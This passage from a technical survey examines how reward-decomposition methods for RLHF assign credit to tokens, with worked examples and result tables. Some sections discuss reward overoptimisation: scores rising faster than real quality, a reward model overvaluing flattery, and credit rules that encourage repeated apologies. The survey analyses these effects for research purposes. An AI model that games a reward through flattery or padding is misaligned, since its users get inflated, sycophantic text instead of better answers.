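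They are less strict about integrated gradients, which they list as another way to divide a predicted reward. Because this method uses information from later in the sequence, they treat its credits as random rewards and object mainly to the extra variance. But variance isn't the only problem. In the film example, nothing is random after the second word, so the Shapley credits have no noise at that point, and more samples wouldn't change the gap of −1.

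### Positive shares of the reward

Attention-based credit also depends on the finished text, because the reward model computes its attention weights after reading every token. Koo and colleagues get similar credit from Shapley values. They use the softmax function to turn these values into positive shares that sum to 1, then multiply each share by the reward.

The Shapley values of 2 and 0 for "not bad" become shares of 0.88 and 0.12, and the values of −3 and 1 for "not good" become 0.02 and 0.98. The table shows the second word's reward-to-go under this rule and the others, using the 90% odds for the continuation value.

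| Division | "bad" | "good" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward for every token | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Left-to-right credit, score of the bare prefix | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Left-to-right credit, continuation value | 0.4 | −3.6 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Softmax of the Shapley values | 0.24 | −1.96 | 2.20 |
| Shapley value, 80% of the reward divided | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1 | −1 |

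The softmax rule favours the right word here because one reward is positive and the other negative, but a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If we add 5 to every score, including the empty text's, the Shapley values and the softmax shares stay the same, while the rewards become 7 and 3. "Bad" now gets 0.12 × 7 = 0.83 and "good" gets 0.98 × 3 = 2.95, so the rule favours the wrong word. Attention weights can cause the same reversal whenever the better reply gives its last word a much smaller share.

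### Repetition, length and late tokens

Interaction terms determine how much of a choice's effect the Shapley value misses. If m of a term's k members come before the current token, reward-to-go leaves out m/k of the term. The token "not" receives half of the +6 for "not bad" and half of the −4 for "not good". These shares are +3 and −2, and the difference between them is the missing 5 points.

Even when the training signal has the right sign, using reward-to-go makes it weaker towards the end of a response. Suppose a response scores 1 if all 100 of its tokens are right, and 0 if any token is missing or wrong. A wrong last token then lowers the reward from 1 to 0. But the Shapley value gives each right token a share of 1/100, so the reward-to-go is 1 for the first token and only 1/100 for the last.

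The Shapley value encourages repetition when one token is enough to earn the reward. Suppose a response gets a reward of 1 if it contains at least one apology. The model has already apologized once and can end with either a second apology or a neutral phrase. The reward is 1 either way, but the second apology gets a Shapley credit of 1/2 and the neutral phrase gets 0. Repeating the apology also lowers the first one's credit from 1 to 1/2, but reward-to-go leaves out that loss because it counts only credit from the current token onward. A third apology would get 1/3 and a fourth 1/4, so each copy still gets more credit than a neutral phrase. Left-to-right credit gives 0 to both repeated apologies and neutral phrases.

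Giving each token an equal share of the reward distorts the length of the model's responses. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes an earlier method, IRCR, that divides the total equally among steps. Suppose a model can stop at token 10 or continue to token 100, with a reward of 1 either way. The reward-to-go at token 10 is 1/10 if it stops and 91/100 if it continues, so training favours the longer response. With a reward of −1, training would favour the shorter one. Cao and colleagues used equal shares as one of their baselines, but their film reviews ranged only from 16 to 24 tokens and their summaries had a fixed length of 53, which limits the effect.

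RUDDER could introduce a milder version of this bias, depending on how it corrects its prediction errors. Its predictions don't exactly match the final reward, so the method adds the difference at the end of the sequence, and every step's reward-to-go includes the full correction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also tried spreading the correction evenly over all steps. With ten steps and a correction of 1, the first step's reward-to-go then includes all of it, but the last step's includes only a tenth.

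### Every prefix-only division is left-to-right credit

We can rule out this bias for every model and every scorer by requiring each credit to depend only on the prompt, the token and the tokens before it. Left-to-right credit is the only kind of division that meets this requirement.

Suppose the credits c_t(x, y_{≤t}) sum to R(x, y) − k(x) for every finished response, where k(x) may depend on the prompt but not on the response. Define

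$$F(x, y_{\le t}) = k(x) + \sum_{s \le t} c_s(x, y_{\le s}).$$

Every term on the right depends only on the prefix, so F is a function of the prefix. Subtracting F's value one token earlier leaves c_t, so each token's credit is the change in F when that token is added to the prefix. F starts at k(x) before the first token and ends at k(x) + R − k(x) = R, the reward for the full response.

The function F needs no special meaning at the intermediate prefixes. For example, one method in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* learns rewards for state-action pairs, trained so that their sum fits the final reward. For a language model, each such reward depends only on the prefix and the next token, so if the fit is exact, the learned rewards are also left-to-right credits. If the fit is not exact, the total reward changes, and so does the objective.

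The only open choice is F, and this choice matters less than it seems. Adding up the credits from position t to the end gives

$$\sum_{s \ge t} c_s = R(x, y) - F(x, y_{<t}).$$

So under this use, dividing the reward is the same as giving every token the full reward minus a baseline that depends on the prefix. Changing F changes how noisy the updates are, but not their average. The unreliable scores that reward models give to unfinished text therefore make training with *RED* noisier without biasing it, as long as training adds up the credits to the end. The same holds when only part of the reward is divided. With a fraction α, "bad" gets 2 + α and "good" gets α − 2, so the gap is 4 for every α.

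If the critic is exact, the choice of F makes no difference, because the advantages are the same. In practice, the critic has to learn its estimates. A critic that starts at 0 and trains on *RED*'s rewards corresponds to one that starts at the reward model's scores and trains on the original reward. The objective is the same, so any improvement must come from faster or less noisy learning.

*RED* makes the broader claim that any division with the same total could replace its own and keep the same optimal policy. This is true of the objective, but it doesn't extend to training with reward-to-go. The paper's robustness test can't reveal the difference. It adds random noise to each token's reward and subtracts the sum of the noise from the last token's reward. This noise averages zero whichever token the model chooses, so it makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them. A test for bias would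 have to let each token's credit depend on later tokens.

### Using credits directly as advantages

Some methods weight each token in the update by its own credit instead of adding up the credits. This removes the noise from later tokens, but the credit must then include the token's expected effect on everything that follows.

According to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, this works when the expected sum of the remaining credits is zero after every step. They call such a division optimal. Each credit then equals the change in the expected final reward, which is the token's advantage. Their policy-gradient version uses the credit alone in place of the usual estimate of an action's value.

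Credits computed from the score of the bare prefix don't meet this condition. Suppose a model can either open with "not", which it always follows with "bad", or answer "fine" and stop. If "not" scores −1, "not bad" scores 2 and "fine" scores 1, using the first token's credit directly as its advantage favours "fine", even though "not bad" scores higher. Treating the same credits as rewards and summing them to the end of the response gives 2 for "not" and 1 for "fine", which favours the right opening.

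Leave-one-out scores are correct for the last token, where they equal left-to-right credit, but they can be wrong for earlier tokens. Suppose the model follows "not" with "bad" and "so" with "good", and that "so good" earns a reward of 4. In "not bad", "not" gets 5, as before. Removing "so" from "so good" lowers the reward from 4 to 3, so "so" gets 1. Using these scores directly favours "not", even though it leads to the lower reward. The comparison is unfair because each opening is scored against a different remaining word, which the model chose to suit that opening.

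*ShapE-GRPO* also uses credits directly, giving each item's Shapley credit to all of that item's tokens. In the earlier travel example, training would therefore favour a second park over the factory tour, although only the tour would raise the expected reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues give a correction for divisions that aren't optimal. Let κ_t be the expected sum of the credits after position t. The corrected credit is

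$$c_t + \kappa_t - \kappa_{t-1}.$$

For the bare-prefix credits with 90% odds, κ is 2.6 after "not" and 0 at the end. The corrected credits are 3 + 0 − 2.6 = 0.4 for "bad" and −1 + 0 − 2.6 = −3.6 for "good", which are the true advantages. This correction requires learning κ, which is as hard as training a critic. Estimating the continuation value from sampled completions avoids the critic but requires more computation.

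This correction doesn't repair Shapley credits because it accounts only for later credits, whereas the Shapley value also moves part of a choice's effect to earlier tokens. When κ is 0.1 after "not", the corrected credits are −0.1 and +0.9, which give the same wrong ranking as an exact critic.

### Using credits as weights on a shared advantage

A third group of methods takes the weight GRPO shares across the whole response and multiplies it by a positive factor for each token. Hu and colleagues base their factors on reward-model gradients. Positive factors can't reverse the sign of any single update, which makes this use look safer than the others.

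Dividing the reward can still reverse a comparison. GRPO compares a response with the average response to the same prompt, not with other ways of continuing the same prefix. Suppose the group's mean reward is 3 because other responses did much better. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the shared weights are 2 − 3 = −1 for "not bad" and −2 − 3 = −5 for "not good". Both are negative, but "bad" should get a smaller penalty than "good".

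Suppose a method assigns factors of 0.2 to "not" and 1.8 to "bad" in "not bad", and 1.7 to "not" and 0.3 to "good" in "not good". Both pairs average 1. The penalty is 1.8 for "bad" and 1.5 for "good", so training favours "good". These factors are invented, and a method that reduces the penalty for helpful words might avoid this case. But keeping the factors positive isn't enough to rule it out.

A factor that depends only on the prefix before the token can't cause this reversal. It would multiply both −1 and −5 by the same number, so "bad" would keep its lead. Such a factor can't distinguish between the tokens that the model might write at a position, but it can give some positions more weight in training than others. This matters because the same parameters determine the choice at every position.

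Another option is to subtract the continuation value of the prefix instead of the group's mean. After "not", the weights would then be 0.4 for "bad" and −3.6 for "good", and no positive factors could reverse their order. This again requires a critic or extra completions. With more than two possible tokens or several possible endings, factors that depend on the finished text can still change the ranking.

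### Repairing a symmetric division

The simplest way to keep using Shapley credits for training is to include the earlier credits in each token's sum. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that when two divisions have the same total for every sequence, they also have the same expected total given any prefix. Giving each token the sum of all the credits, including those before it, is therefore unbiased. But that sum is the full reward, so the method is the same as REINFORCE and the division has no benefit.

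A more informative repair is to credit each token with its own Shapley value plus the changes it causes in the values of earlier tokens. When the response is only "not", the Shapley value of "not" is −1. Adding "bad" raises that value by 3, to +2, and "bad" has a value of 0, so "bad" gets a credit of +3. Adding "good" instead lowers the value of "not" by 2, to −3, and "good" has a value of +1, so "good" gets a credit of −1. These are the left-to-right credits. The two methods always agree because the Shapley values of a prefix sum to its score, so each new token gets the entire change in score.

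Larger units reduce the bias without removing symmetry. *SCAR* puts a phrase's credit on its last token, so the reward-to-go of every token in the phrase includes the whole credit. If "not bad" and "not good" are single phrases, their second words get 2 and −2, a gap of 4. Bias remains only where a choice changes the credit of earlier phrases. Larger units also make the division less detailed, and a response that forms a single unit is not divided.

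Dividing a smaller part of the reward also helps. In the film example, any α below 0.8 gives the correct sign, but this limit depends on the scores. In general, the limit is the true gap in reward between two choices divided by the difference they make to earlier Shapley credits, if that difference has the same sign as the gap. When two choices earn nearly the same reward but interact very differently with the earlier text, the limit can be close to 0. With the two apologies, the true gap is 0, so every positive α favours repetition.

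## What have the training experiments shown?

Only experiments can show how often dividing the reward reverses a training signal in practice. Most published experiments compare a divided reward with an undivided one. The largest model trained in any of them has 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

### Gains over an undivided reward

*RED* first appeared in November 2024, and its oldest model, LLaMA-7B, dates from 2023. One test used Nectar, a set of chat prompts with ranked responses. The researchers fine-tuned each model on good answers, then trained it with PPO, dividing the reward in different ways. The table gives the reward model's average score on test prompts.

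| Model | Before PPO | Undivided reward | Attention credit | Left-to-right credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.014 | 4.155 | – | 4.504 |

On summaries of Reddit posts, left-to-right credit barely raised the score with LLaMA-7B (0.218 to 0.222) but raised it by more than a point with Qwen2.5 (0.623 to 1.668).

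A third test used one scorer for helpfulness and another for harm, and divided each score among the tokens separately. Three of the comparisons trained on half the difference between the two scores. Left-to-right credit raised this measure in one comparison (from 0.50 to 0.65) and lowered it in the other two (from 0.24 to 0.11 and from 7.66 to 7.50). In the worst case, the model became more helpful, but its share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

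Cao and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, continued film reviews, Pythia-1B summarized Reddit posts, and OpenLLaMA-7B followed instructions. For each task, all methods used PPO and started from the same fine-tuned model. The scores are averages over five random seeds.

| Task | Undivided reward | Equal shares | *SCAR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
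| Reddit summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Attention credit reached 2.85 on the summaries. On the same task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as units and 7 with phrases. The two versions earned similar rewards in a single run each. Token-level training took too much compute to repeat, so the five-seed average for summaries presumably comes from phrase-level training. Reward-to-go also causes less bias in Shapley credit with phrases than with tokens, so this average is weak evidence about token-level training.

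Koo and colleagues estimate token effects by masking different sets of tokens, scoring the masked responses and fitting a linear formula to the scores:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i.$$

Here z_i is 1 if token i remains and 0 if it is masked, and φ_i is the token's estimated effect. The paper tests two standard methods for this fit. LIME gives more weight to masked texts that are close to the full response, while SHAP sets the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. A softmax then turns the effects into positive shares of the reward. The basic version gives these shares a weight of 0.8 and the undivided reward a weight of 0.2.

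A tuned version searches for better weights with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next weights. It runs 25 short training trials of 80 examples each, scores each trial by the reward on held-out prompts, and then trains in full with the best weights. In the table, HH is Anthropic's helpfulness data, and UltraFeedback is a second set of prompts, used with a smaller model. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before PPO, adjusted for length.

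| Division | HH reward | HH win rate | UltraFeedback reward | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided reward | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

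SHAP credit raised the win rate but lowered the reward on one dataset, and did the reverse on the other. The best results came from tuning, but the undivided reward had no comparable search. Adding attention as a third source brought the reward on HH below what training with the undivided reward achieved, even though the search could have set attention's weight to zero. Koo and colleagues suspect that the search's 25 trials were too few.

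The win rates are also imprecise. On the helpfulness questions alone, the model trained on the undivided reward won 56.34% of comparisons, plus or minus 4.03 points.

### Higher reward, smaller gains in quality

Training can raise a reward model's score without improving the text as much, because it also reinforces text that the reward model scores too highly. Cao and colleagues' summarization experiments suggest that this happened. *SCAR*'s summaries scored 2.75 points higher than those from training with the undivided reward. Under the usual formula for reward models, that gap predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring summary about 94% of the time (σ(2.75) = 0.94), but Gemini 2.5 Pro rated *SCAR*'s summaries better in 61.2% of comparisons.

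Given the gap of 1.5 points in reward, *SCAR*'s summaries should be preferred to attention credit's 82% of the time, but the judge preferred them 60.3% of the time. These predictions are rough, because they use average scores and an AI judge in place of the human annotators. Still, attention credit raised the reward by 1.25 points over the undivided reward, yet its summaries lost to *SCAR*'s about as often as the undivided reward's did. On instructions, the predicted and actual preferences for *SCAR* over the undivided reward were much closer, at 59% and 56.3%.

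*RED* shows a similar gap. With LLaMA3 on Nectar, training with left-to-right credit produced a reward 1.66 points higher than training with the undivided reward. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the model before PPO. The model trained with left-to-right credit won 44.5% of these comparisons and lost 31.5%, a margin of 13 percentage points. The one trained with the undivided reward won 38% and lost 25.5%, a margin of 12.5.

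The paper's human evaluation is more favourable to left-to-right credit. Twenty participants each answered ten questions per dataset, choosing the best of three responses and sometimes more than one. On Nectar, they chose the response from the model trained with left-to-right credit 42% of the time, compared with 23.5% for the model trained with the undivided reward. On summaries, the figures were 46.5% and 36.5%.

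### Why inaccurate credit can still help

*RED*'s robustness test added random noise to the credits. At the highest setting, the noise varied as much as the credits within the response, but training still reached a higher reward than it did with the undivided reward.

PPO's settings suggest a reason. PPO implementations usually compute a token's weight as

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

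where r_t is the reward at token t, V_t is the critic's estimate just before that token, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The experiments in *RED* used λ = 0.95. Suppose that the critic has learned nothing yet and returns 0 everywhere. If the whole reward arrives at the end, a token 100 places earlier receives only 0.95¹⁰⁰ of it, or about 0.6%. Early tokens get almost no signal until the critic has learned to forecast the reward.

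Any rule that places some reward near each token avoids part of this delay, even if it divides the reward crudely. This could explain why dividing the reward equally worked better than leaving it undivided on two of Cao and colleagues' three tasks. It also fits Koo and colleagues' finding that the critic's prediction error was much lower with SHAP and LIME credits than with the undivided reward.

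Left-to-right credit is guaranteed to leave the average update unchanged when λ = 1. With a smaller λ, such as 0.95, an inaccurate critic can change it.

Another test in *RED* shows how much results can change for other reasons. The researchers spread the prompt's score, which left-to-right credits leave out of the total, evenly over the tokens. This can't change which response to a prompt is best. The reward hardly changed on training prompts (3.345 to 3.339), but it fell from 3.475 to 2.772 on test prompts. That drop is about a third of *RED*'s lead over the undivided reward. Spreading the score evenly can slightly bias the length of responses, which may explain some of the drop.

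### Better information or better placement?

Wu and colleagues' P2T method gave one of the largest gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 28.8% of the problems in AIME24, a 2024 mathematics competition, after training with GRPO alone, and 40.3% after training with GRPO and P2T together. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the difference is about three and a half problems per attempt. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 53.8%.

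GRPO alone used only the correctness of the final answer, while P2T also used a process reward model's step scores. A difference in their results could therefore come from the extra information, from the way P2T distributes it among tokens, or from both. The paper's ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, help separate these effects.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0% |
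| Step score added to every token | 50.6% |
| P2T | 53.8% |
| P2T, keeping the sign of each token's influence | 52.6% |
| P2T with the average embedding as the replacement | 52.5% |
| P2T with an all-zero embedding as the replacement | 51.4% |
| P2T with an end-of-turn marker as the replacement | 50.3% |

The step scores account for 2.6 of the 5.8 points gained, and the division within steps for the other 3.2. The gain also depends on which replacement token P2T uses to measure influence. Using the end-of-turn marker instead of padding lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, to slightly below that of undivided step scores. Wu and colleagues suggest that the scorer treats this marker as a sign that the response is complete, so the comparison measures more than the effect of removing a token.

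The 3.2-point difference is surprising because the shares are so small. In a step of 100 tokens, P2T's shares average 0.5% of the step's score, on top of the full score that every token receives. Halving or doubling the shares changed average accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The difference may arise because a few tokens receive most of the influence, but run-to-run variation could also contribute. The paper lists one figure per setting and no spread across training runs.

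One comparison in the same paper comes close to testing order. From the same starting model, GRPO reached an average accuracy of 33.5% on mathematics and programming, PRIME reached 36.0% and P2T reached 40.7%. PRIME's log-ratio credits are left-to-right, while P2T estimates leave-one-out credits. But the two methods also use different scorers, which could account for the entire 4.7-point gap between them. PRIME learns its scorer from right and wrong final answers, and P2T starts with one already trained to judge steps.

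Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) test placement more cleanly in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*. They train models with several rewards at once. A database query, for example, earns separate rewards for using the right format, running without errors and returning the right result. For each reward, the model recomputes its predictions for its own response with and without the information the checker uses, such as an error message. Tokens whose predictions change most get a larger share of that reward's training weight. The weighting factors average 1 over the response, so each reward's total weight stays the same.

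A 7-billion-parameter programming model reached 71.55% accuracy on database queries when trained with equal weights and 73.15% with this method. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response lowered accuracy to 71.03%. The spread across training runs was about 0.2 to 0.3 points for the first two results, so the gain appears to depend on which tokens get the larger weights.

This training has no critic, so uneven weights can't help by giving a critic earlier feedback. Shuffling also breaks the link between tokens and their credit, whereas the noise in *RED* preserves it on average, so the two tests are compatible.

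### No single axiom explains the results

The studies disagree most clearly about attention credit. The table compares it with an undivided reward under PPO. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the reward models differ between rows.

| Study and task | Model | Undivided reward | Attention credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RED*, Nectar | LLaMA-7B | 1.455 | −0.428 |
| *RED*, Reddit summaries | LLaMA-7B | 0.218 | 0.151 |
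| *RED*, Reddit summaries | LLaMA3-8B | 1.883 | 1.682 |
| Cao and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 2.85 |
| Koo and colleagues, HH | OpenLLaMA-7B | 5.94 | 6.24 |

Attention credit hurts results on Reddit summaries in one study and helps in another. It satisfies full allocation in both, so that axiom can't explain the difference. Equal shares also satisfy full allocation and give mixed results, while P2T does well even though it violates both full allocation and linearity.

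The ability to give negative credit doesn't explain the pattern either. It might explain why left-to-right credit did better than attention credit in *RED*, but P2T worked better with unsigned credit.

Scores may differ more between implementations than between rules for dividing the reward. Cao and colleagues switched training code for summaries because they had trouble reproducing earlier results. On the HH data, they and Koo and colleagues both trained OpenLLaMA-7B with the same 3-billion-parameter reward model. The model trained with an undivided reward scored 6.93 in one study and 5.94 in the other. This 0.99 gap is larger than the best gain either study got on this task from dividing the reward (0.38 and 0.64).

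### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same model once with left-to-right credit and once with Shapley credit, and neither does *ShapE-GRPO*. *SCAR* doesn't include *RED* among its baselines, although *RED* appeared earlier. Gains reported in separate papers can't replace a direct comparison because the models, scorers and code all differ.

Zhang recommends testing credit methods with the same model, data, optimizer and number of sampled responses. A test of order dependence also needs the same units and coalition values. *RED* and *SCAR* can give the same prefix different values because *SCAR* adds blanks for the missing text.

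An exact comparison would be feasible with responses of eight phrases. The reward model would score all 2⁸ = 256 coalitions of each response's phrases once. Left-to-right credit would use nine of these scores, and Shapley credit would use all of them. Exact Shapley values would also avoid the Owen value's dependence on the parser. Other versions, all with the same total, could use the undivided reward, equal shares, Shapley credits shuffled among the phrases, and mixtures of left-to-right and Shapley credit.

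The first runs should use λ = 1, so that any reliable difference between left-to-right credit and the undivided reward must come from noise or the speed of learning. Shapley credit can also differ because of bias. Researchers could measure that bias without fully training a model by freezing it, sampling many responses to the same prompts, and comparing each rule's average update with that of the undivided reward. Repeating the experiment with λ = 0.95 would show how much the results depend on a common PPO setting.

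Choosing particular scorers would make the predictions more precise. If the scorer adds up separate phrase scores, the two rules give identical credits, so any difference in results would come from a fault in the setup. If one apology is enough for the full reward, the bias in Shapley credit should make the model apologize more often. Training with an ordinary reward model would then test whether such effects are large enough to matter, as measured by both the reward and an independent judge.

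The comparison would need many training runs. On film reviews, Cao and colleagues report a spread of 0.86 across five runs with the undivided reward. If that is a standard deviation and results under both rules vary that much, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.54, so a gap of less than about one point would be hard to distinguish from chance.

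## When do order effects mislead someone reading token scores?

Training averages credits over many thousands of responses, so many errors in individual credits cancel out. Someone who reads the credits of a single response doesn't benefit from this averaging. They might want to find a phrase that a reward model overvalues, the step where a solution went wrong, or the token that caused a failure. The same credits can help them identify one of these correctly but mislead them about another.

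### A flattering phrase used twice

Suppose a reward model overvalues flattery. A reply contains "Great question!" at the start and again near the end, and it scores 1 point more if the phrase appears at least once. An engineer wants to remove whatever is inflating the score. Left-to-right credit gives 1 to the first use and 0 to the second, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2. Leave-one-out gives both 0, because removing either one alone doesn't change the score.

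An engineer reading the left-to-right credits might delete the first use. This repair fails because the response still gets the point for the second use. If the engineer then recomputes the credits, the second use gets the full point instead of 0.

The table treats each credit as a forecast of how far the score would fall if we deleted the phrase.

| Deleted | Actual fall | Left-to-right | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
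|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second use | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both uses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rules are right about deleting both uses because they allocate the full reward. Leave-one-out is right about each single deletion, but someone who adds up its credits will wrongly conclude that the flattery is harmless. No pair of credits can get all three rows right, because both credits would have to be 0 and also add up to 1. The engineer has to delete both uses and score the result.

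A token's credit can also mislead a reader about whether deleting the token would raise or lower the score. In "not bad", the left-to-right credit of "not" is −1, but deleting the word lowers the score by 5.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods that satisfy full allocation and a form of linearity, including integrated gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP. It proves that, for moderately flexible classes of models, these methods' credits don't guarantee that a user can predict how a model responds to a changed input better than by random guessing. A guarantee would need strong assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm. The credits may still be informative for a particular reward model, but we have to test changed texts to find out.

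Order effects like these also occur in ordinary prediction models. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a model to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. Adding his ticket class before his age lowered the prediction by about 7 percentage points, but adding it after his age raised the prediction by 48 points. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would draw the wrong conclusion about second-class tickets in general.

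### Where did the response go wrong?

Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem 70% of the time. In one attempt it makes a sign error, from which it never recovers, and then writes a wrong final answer. We value a set of steps by the expected reward when we keep those steps fixed and let the model write the rest. This is 0.7 when neither the sign error nor the wrong answer is fixed, and 0 when either or both are.

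Either step alone loses the whole 0.7, just as either use of the flattering phrase alone gained the point. Left-to-right credit gives −0.7 to the sign error and 0 to the final answer. The Shapley value is −0.35 for each, and leave-one-out gives 0 to each.

This time the left-to-right credits are useful, because the model had a good chance until it made the sign error and no chance afterwards. The Shapley value puts half the blame on the final answer, which only carries the error forward. If five more lines carried the wrong value, and each alone was enough to rule out a correct answer, the Shapley value would give each of the seven steps −0.1.

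The two cases call for different rules because the repairs differ. Deleting a phrase leaves the rest of the text in place, including any other copies of the phrase. Correcting a choice means returning to the prefix before it and having the model regenerate the rest, so it doesn't matter that a later step would also have been enough to ruin the answer.

### First-error labels

Research on process supervision, which trains models to judge individual steps as well as final answers, also focuses on the first error. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to check 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems and mark only the first error, if there was one. They explain that the correctness of later steps is ambiguous. For example, if a step calculates x = 2 when the right value is 3, the next step can apply valid algebra to the wrong number.

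*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes instead of isolated steps. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too. If F is 1 for a sound prefix and 0 for a faulty one, left-to-right credit is −1 at the first error and 0 everywhere else, so a first-error label is a form of left-to-right credit. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) finds errors similarly, by choosing the first step where a trained scorer's estimate of the prefix's validity falls below 0.5.

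Finding the first error is difficult even for experts. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because too few annotators agreed. Among the remaining faulty solutions from Omni-MATH, the hardest problem set, the first three experts all agreed in only 47.8% of cases. Models also have trouble finding the first error in a software agent's steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest model judged individual steps correctly 81.6% of the time but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. The paper suggests that one early mistake causes others, which makes the original harder to identify. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, a model looking for its own error is told to find the step where it originated, because a misreading can look fine for several steps before it causes visible trouble.

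### A wrong step and a lost chance can be different steps

Errors and drops in continuation value don't always coincide. A model may make a slip that it usually corrects later, or choose a valid approach that it can't finish. Zheng and colleagues also found errors in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer on grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by training scorers on step labels from three sources. For the continuation labels, a model completed the solution eight times from each step. The table shows how well each scorer found the first error in *ProcessBench* solutions, and how often the answer was correct when the scorer chose the best of eight solutions. The F1 score combines accuracy on faulty and fully correct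 solutions.

| Source of labels | Training examples | First-error F1 | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human experts | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Continuation labels were the worst for finding errors and the best, by a small margin, for choosing solutions, although a simple majority vote among the eight answers did better, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the continuations and the language model agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40% of the data. Continuation values alone are therefore not a reliable way to tell which step is false.

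Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, look for the step at which a solution became unrecoverable. Because a solution can recover after a low value, they assign each step the highest continuation value at that step or any later one. The failing step is the first whose assigned value is 0.1 or less. If the continuation values after four steps are 0.6, 0.05, 0.4 and 0, the failing step is the fourth rather than the second, because the value rises to 0.4 at the third. This rule uses later steps, which is fine for diagnosis but could bias training.

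Another rule is to pick the first step with the lowest estimated value, but Subhnil and colleagues report that the two rules rarely give the same step. They also found that more than half of the wrong solutions had no failing step because the estimated chance of success was never above 0.1, even before the model began writing. In a smaller group of wrong solutions, the chance stayed above 0.1 at every point they measured. In both cases, one token will still have the most negative score, and a reader may wrongly blame it.

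Estimating continuation values takes many extra completions, so a method that needs less computation would be useful. Subhnil and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to locate the failing step from the model's internal states. With a 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically for this task did not beat, in any of the ten runs, a rule that guesses a late step from the solution's length alone.

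Continuation value can also give little credit to a step that the answer needs, if the model was almost certain to write it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses resampling to distinguish such predetermined calculations from the planning sentences that lead to them. Deleting the calculation might ruin the solution, but choosing a different plan would have changed the solution's course.

### What changing the order can't repair

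Using more orders makes the average more precise, but it doesn't help if the scores being averaged are unreliable. Rashid and colleagues proved that the usual training of reward models does not determine how they score fragments. Most coalitions are fragments with gaps in the middle, so their scores are doubtful.

The change in score when text is deleted can also reflect whether the response still looks complete. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for mathematics by removing different parts of their input. Removing the question generally changed the scores least, while cutting the solution down to its final answer changed them most. When one reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, its average accuracy was 66.1% without the question and 66.5% with it.

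Deleting text can lower the score sharply just because the response is now incomplete, whatever the deleted text contained. A small fall doesn't show that the deleted text was irrelevant to correctness, since even deleting the question can cause only a small fall. Replacing a span with neutral text of the same kind reduces the first problem, because the response remains complete.

Scores at different positions may not be comparable. Xie and colleagues found that the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses grew as the model read longer openings of each. One reward model reached 63% of its largest gap after 15 tokens, while a smaller one needed 35 tokens for a similar result. Small left-to-right credits near the start of a response may partly reflect that the scorer has too little text to judge.

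Attention credit doesn't add tokens one at a time, so it has no order to average over, but it has a separate fault. In the film review from Cao and colleagues, it gave a large share of the reward to the final full stop. A plausible explanation is that earlier layers had already gathered information from the sentence at that position, and the last layer read it from there. If so, the weight reflects where the network stored the information and is a poor guide to which words it came from. Replacing the full stop and scoring the text again would show whether the punctuation itself matters.

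### Compared with what?

Even with perfect scores, a token's credit depends on which token it is compared with. In the earlier example, "bad" was 4 points better than "good" after "not". If "not terrible" scores 3, "bad" is 1 point worse than "terrible" in the same position.

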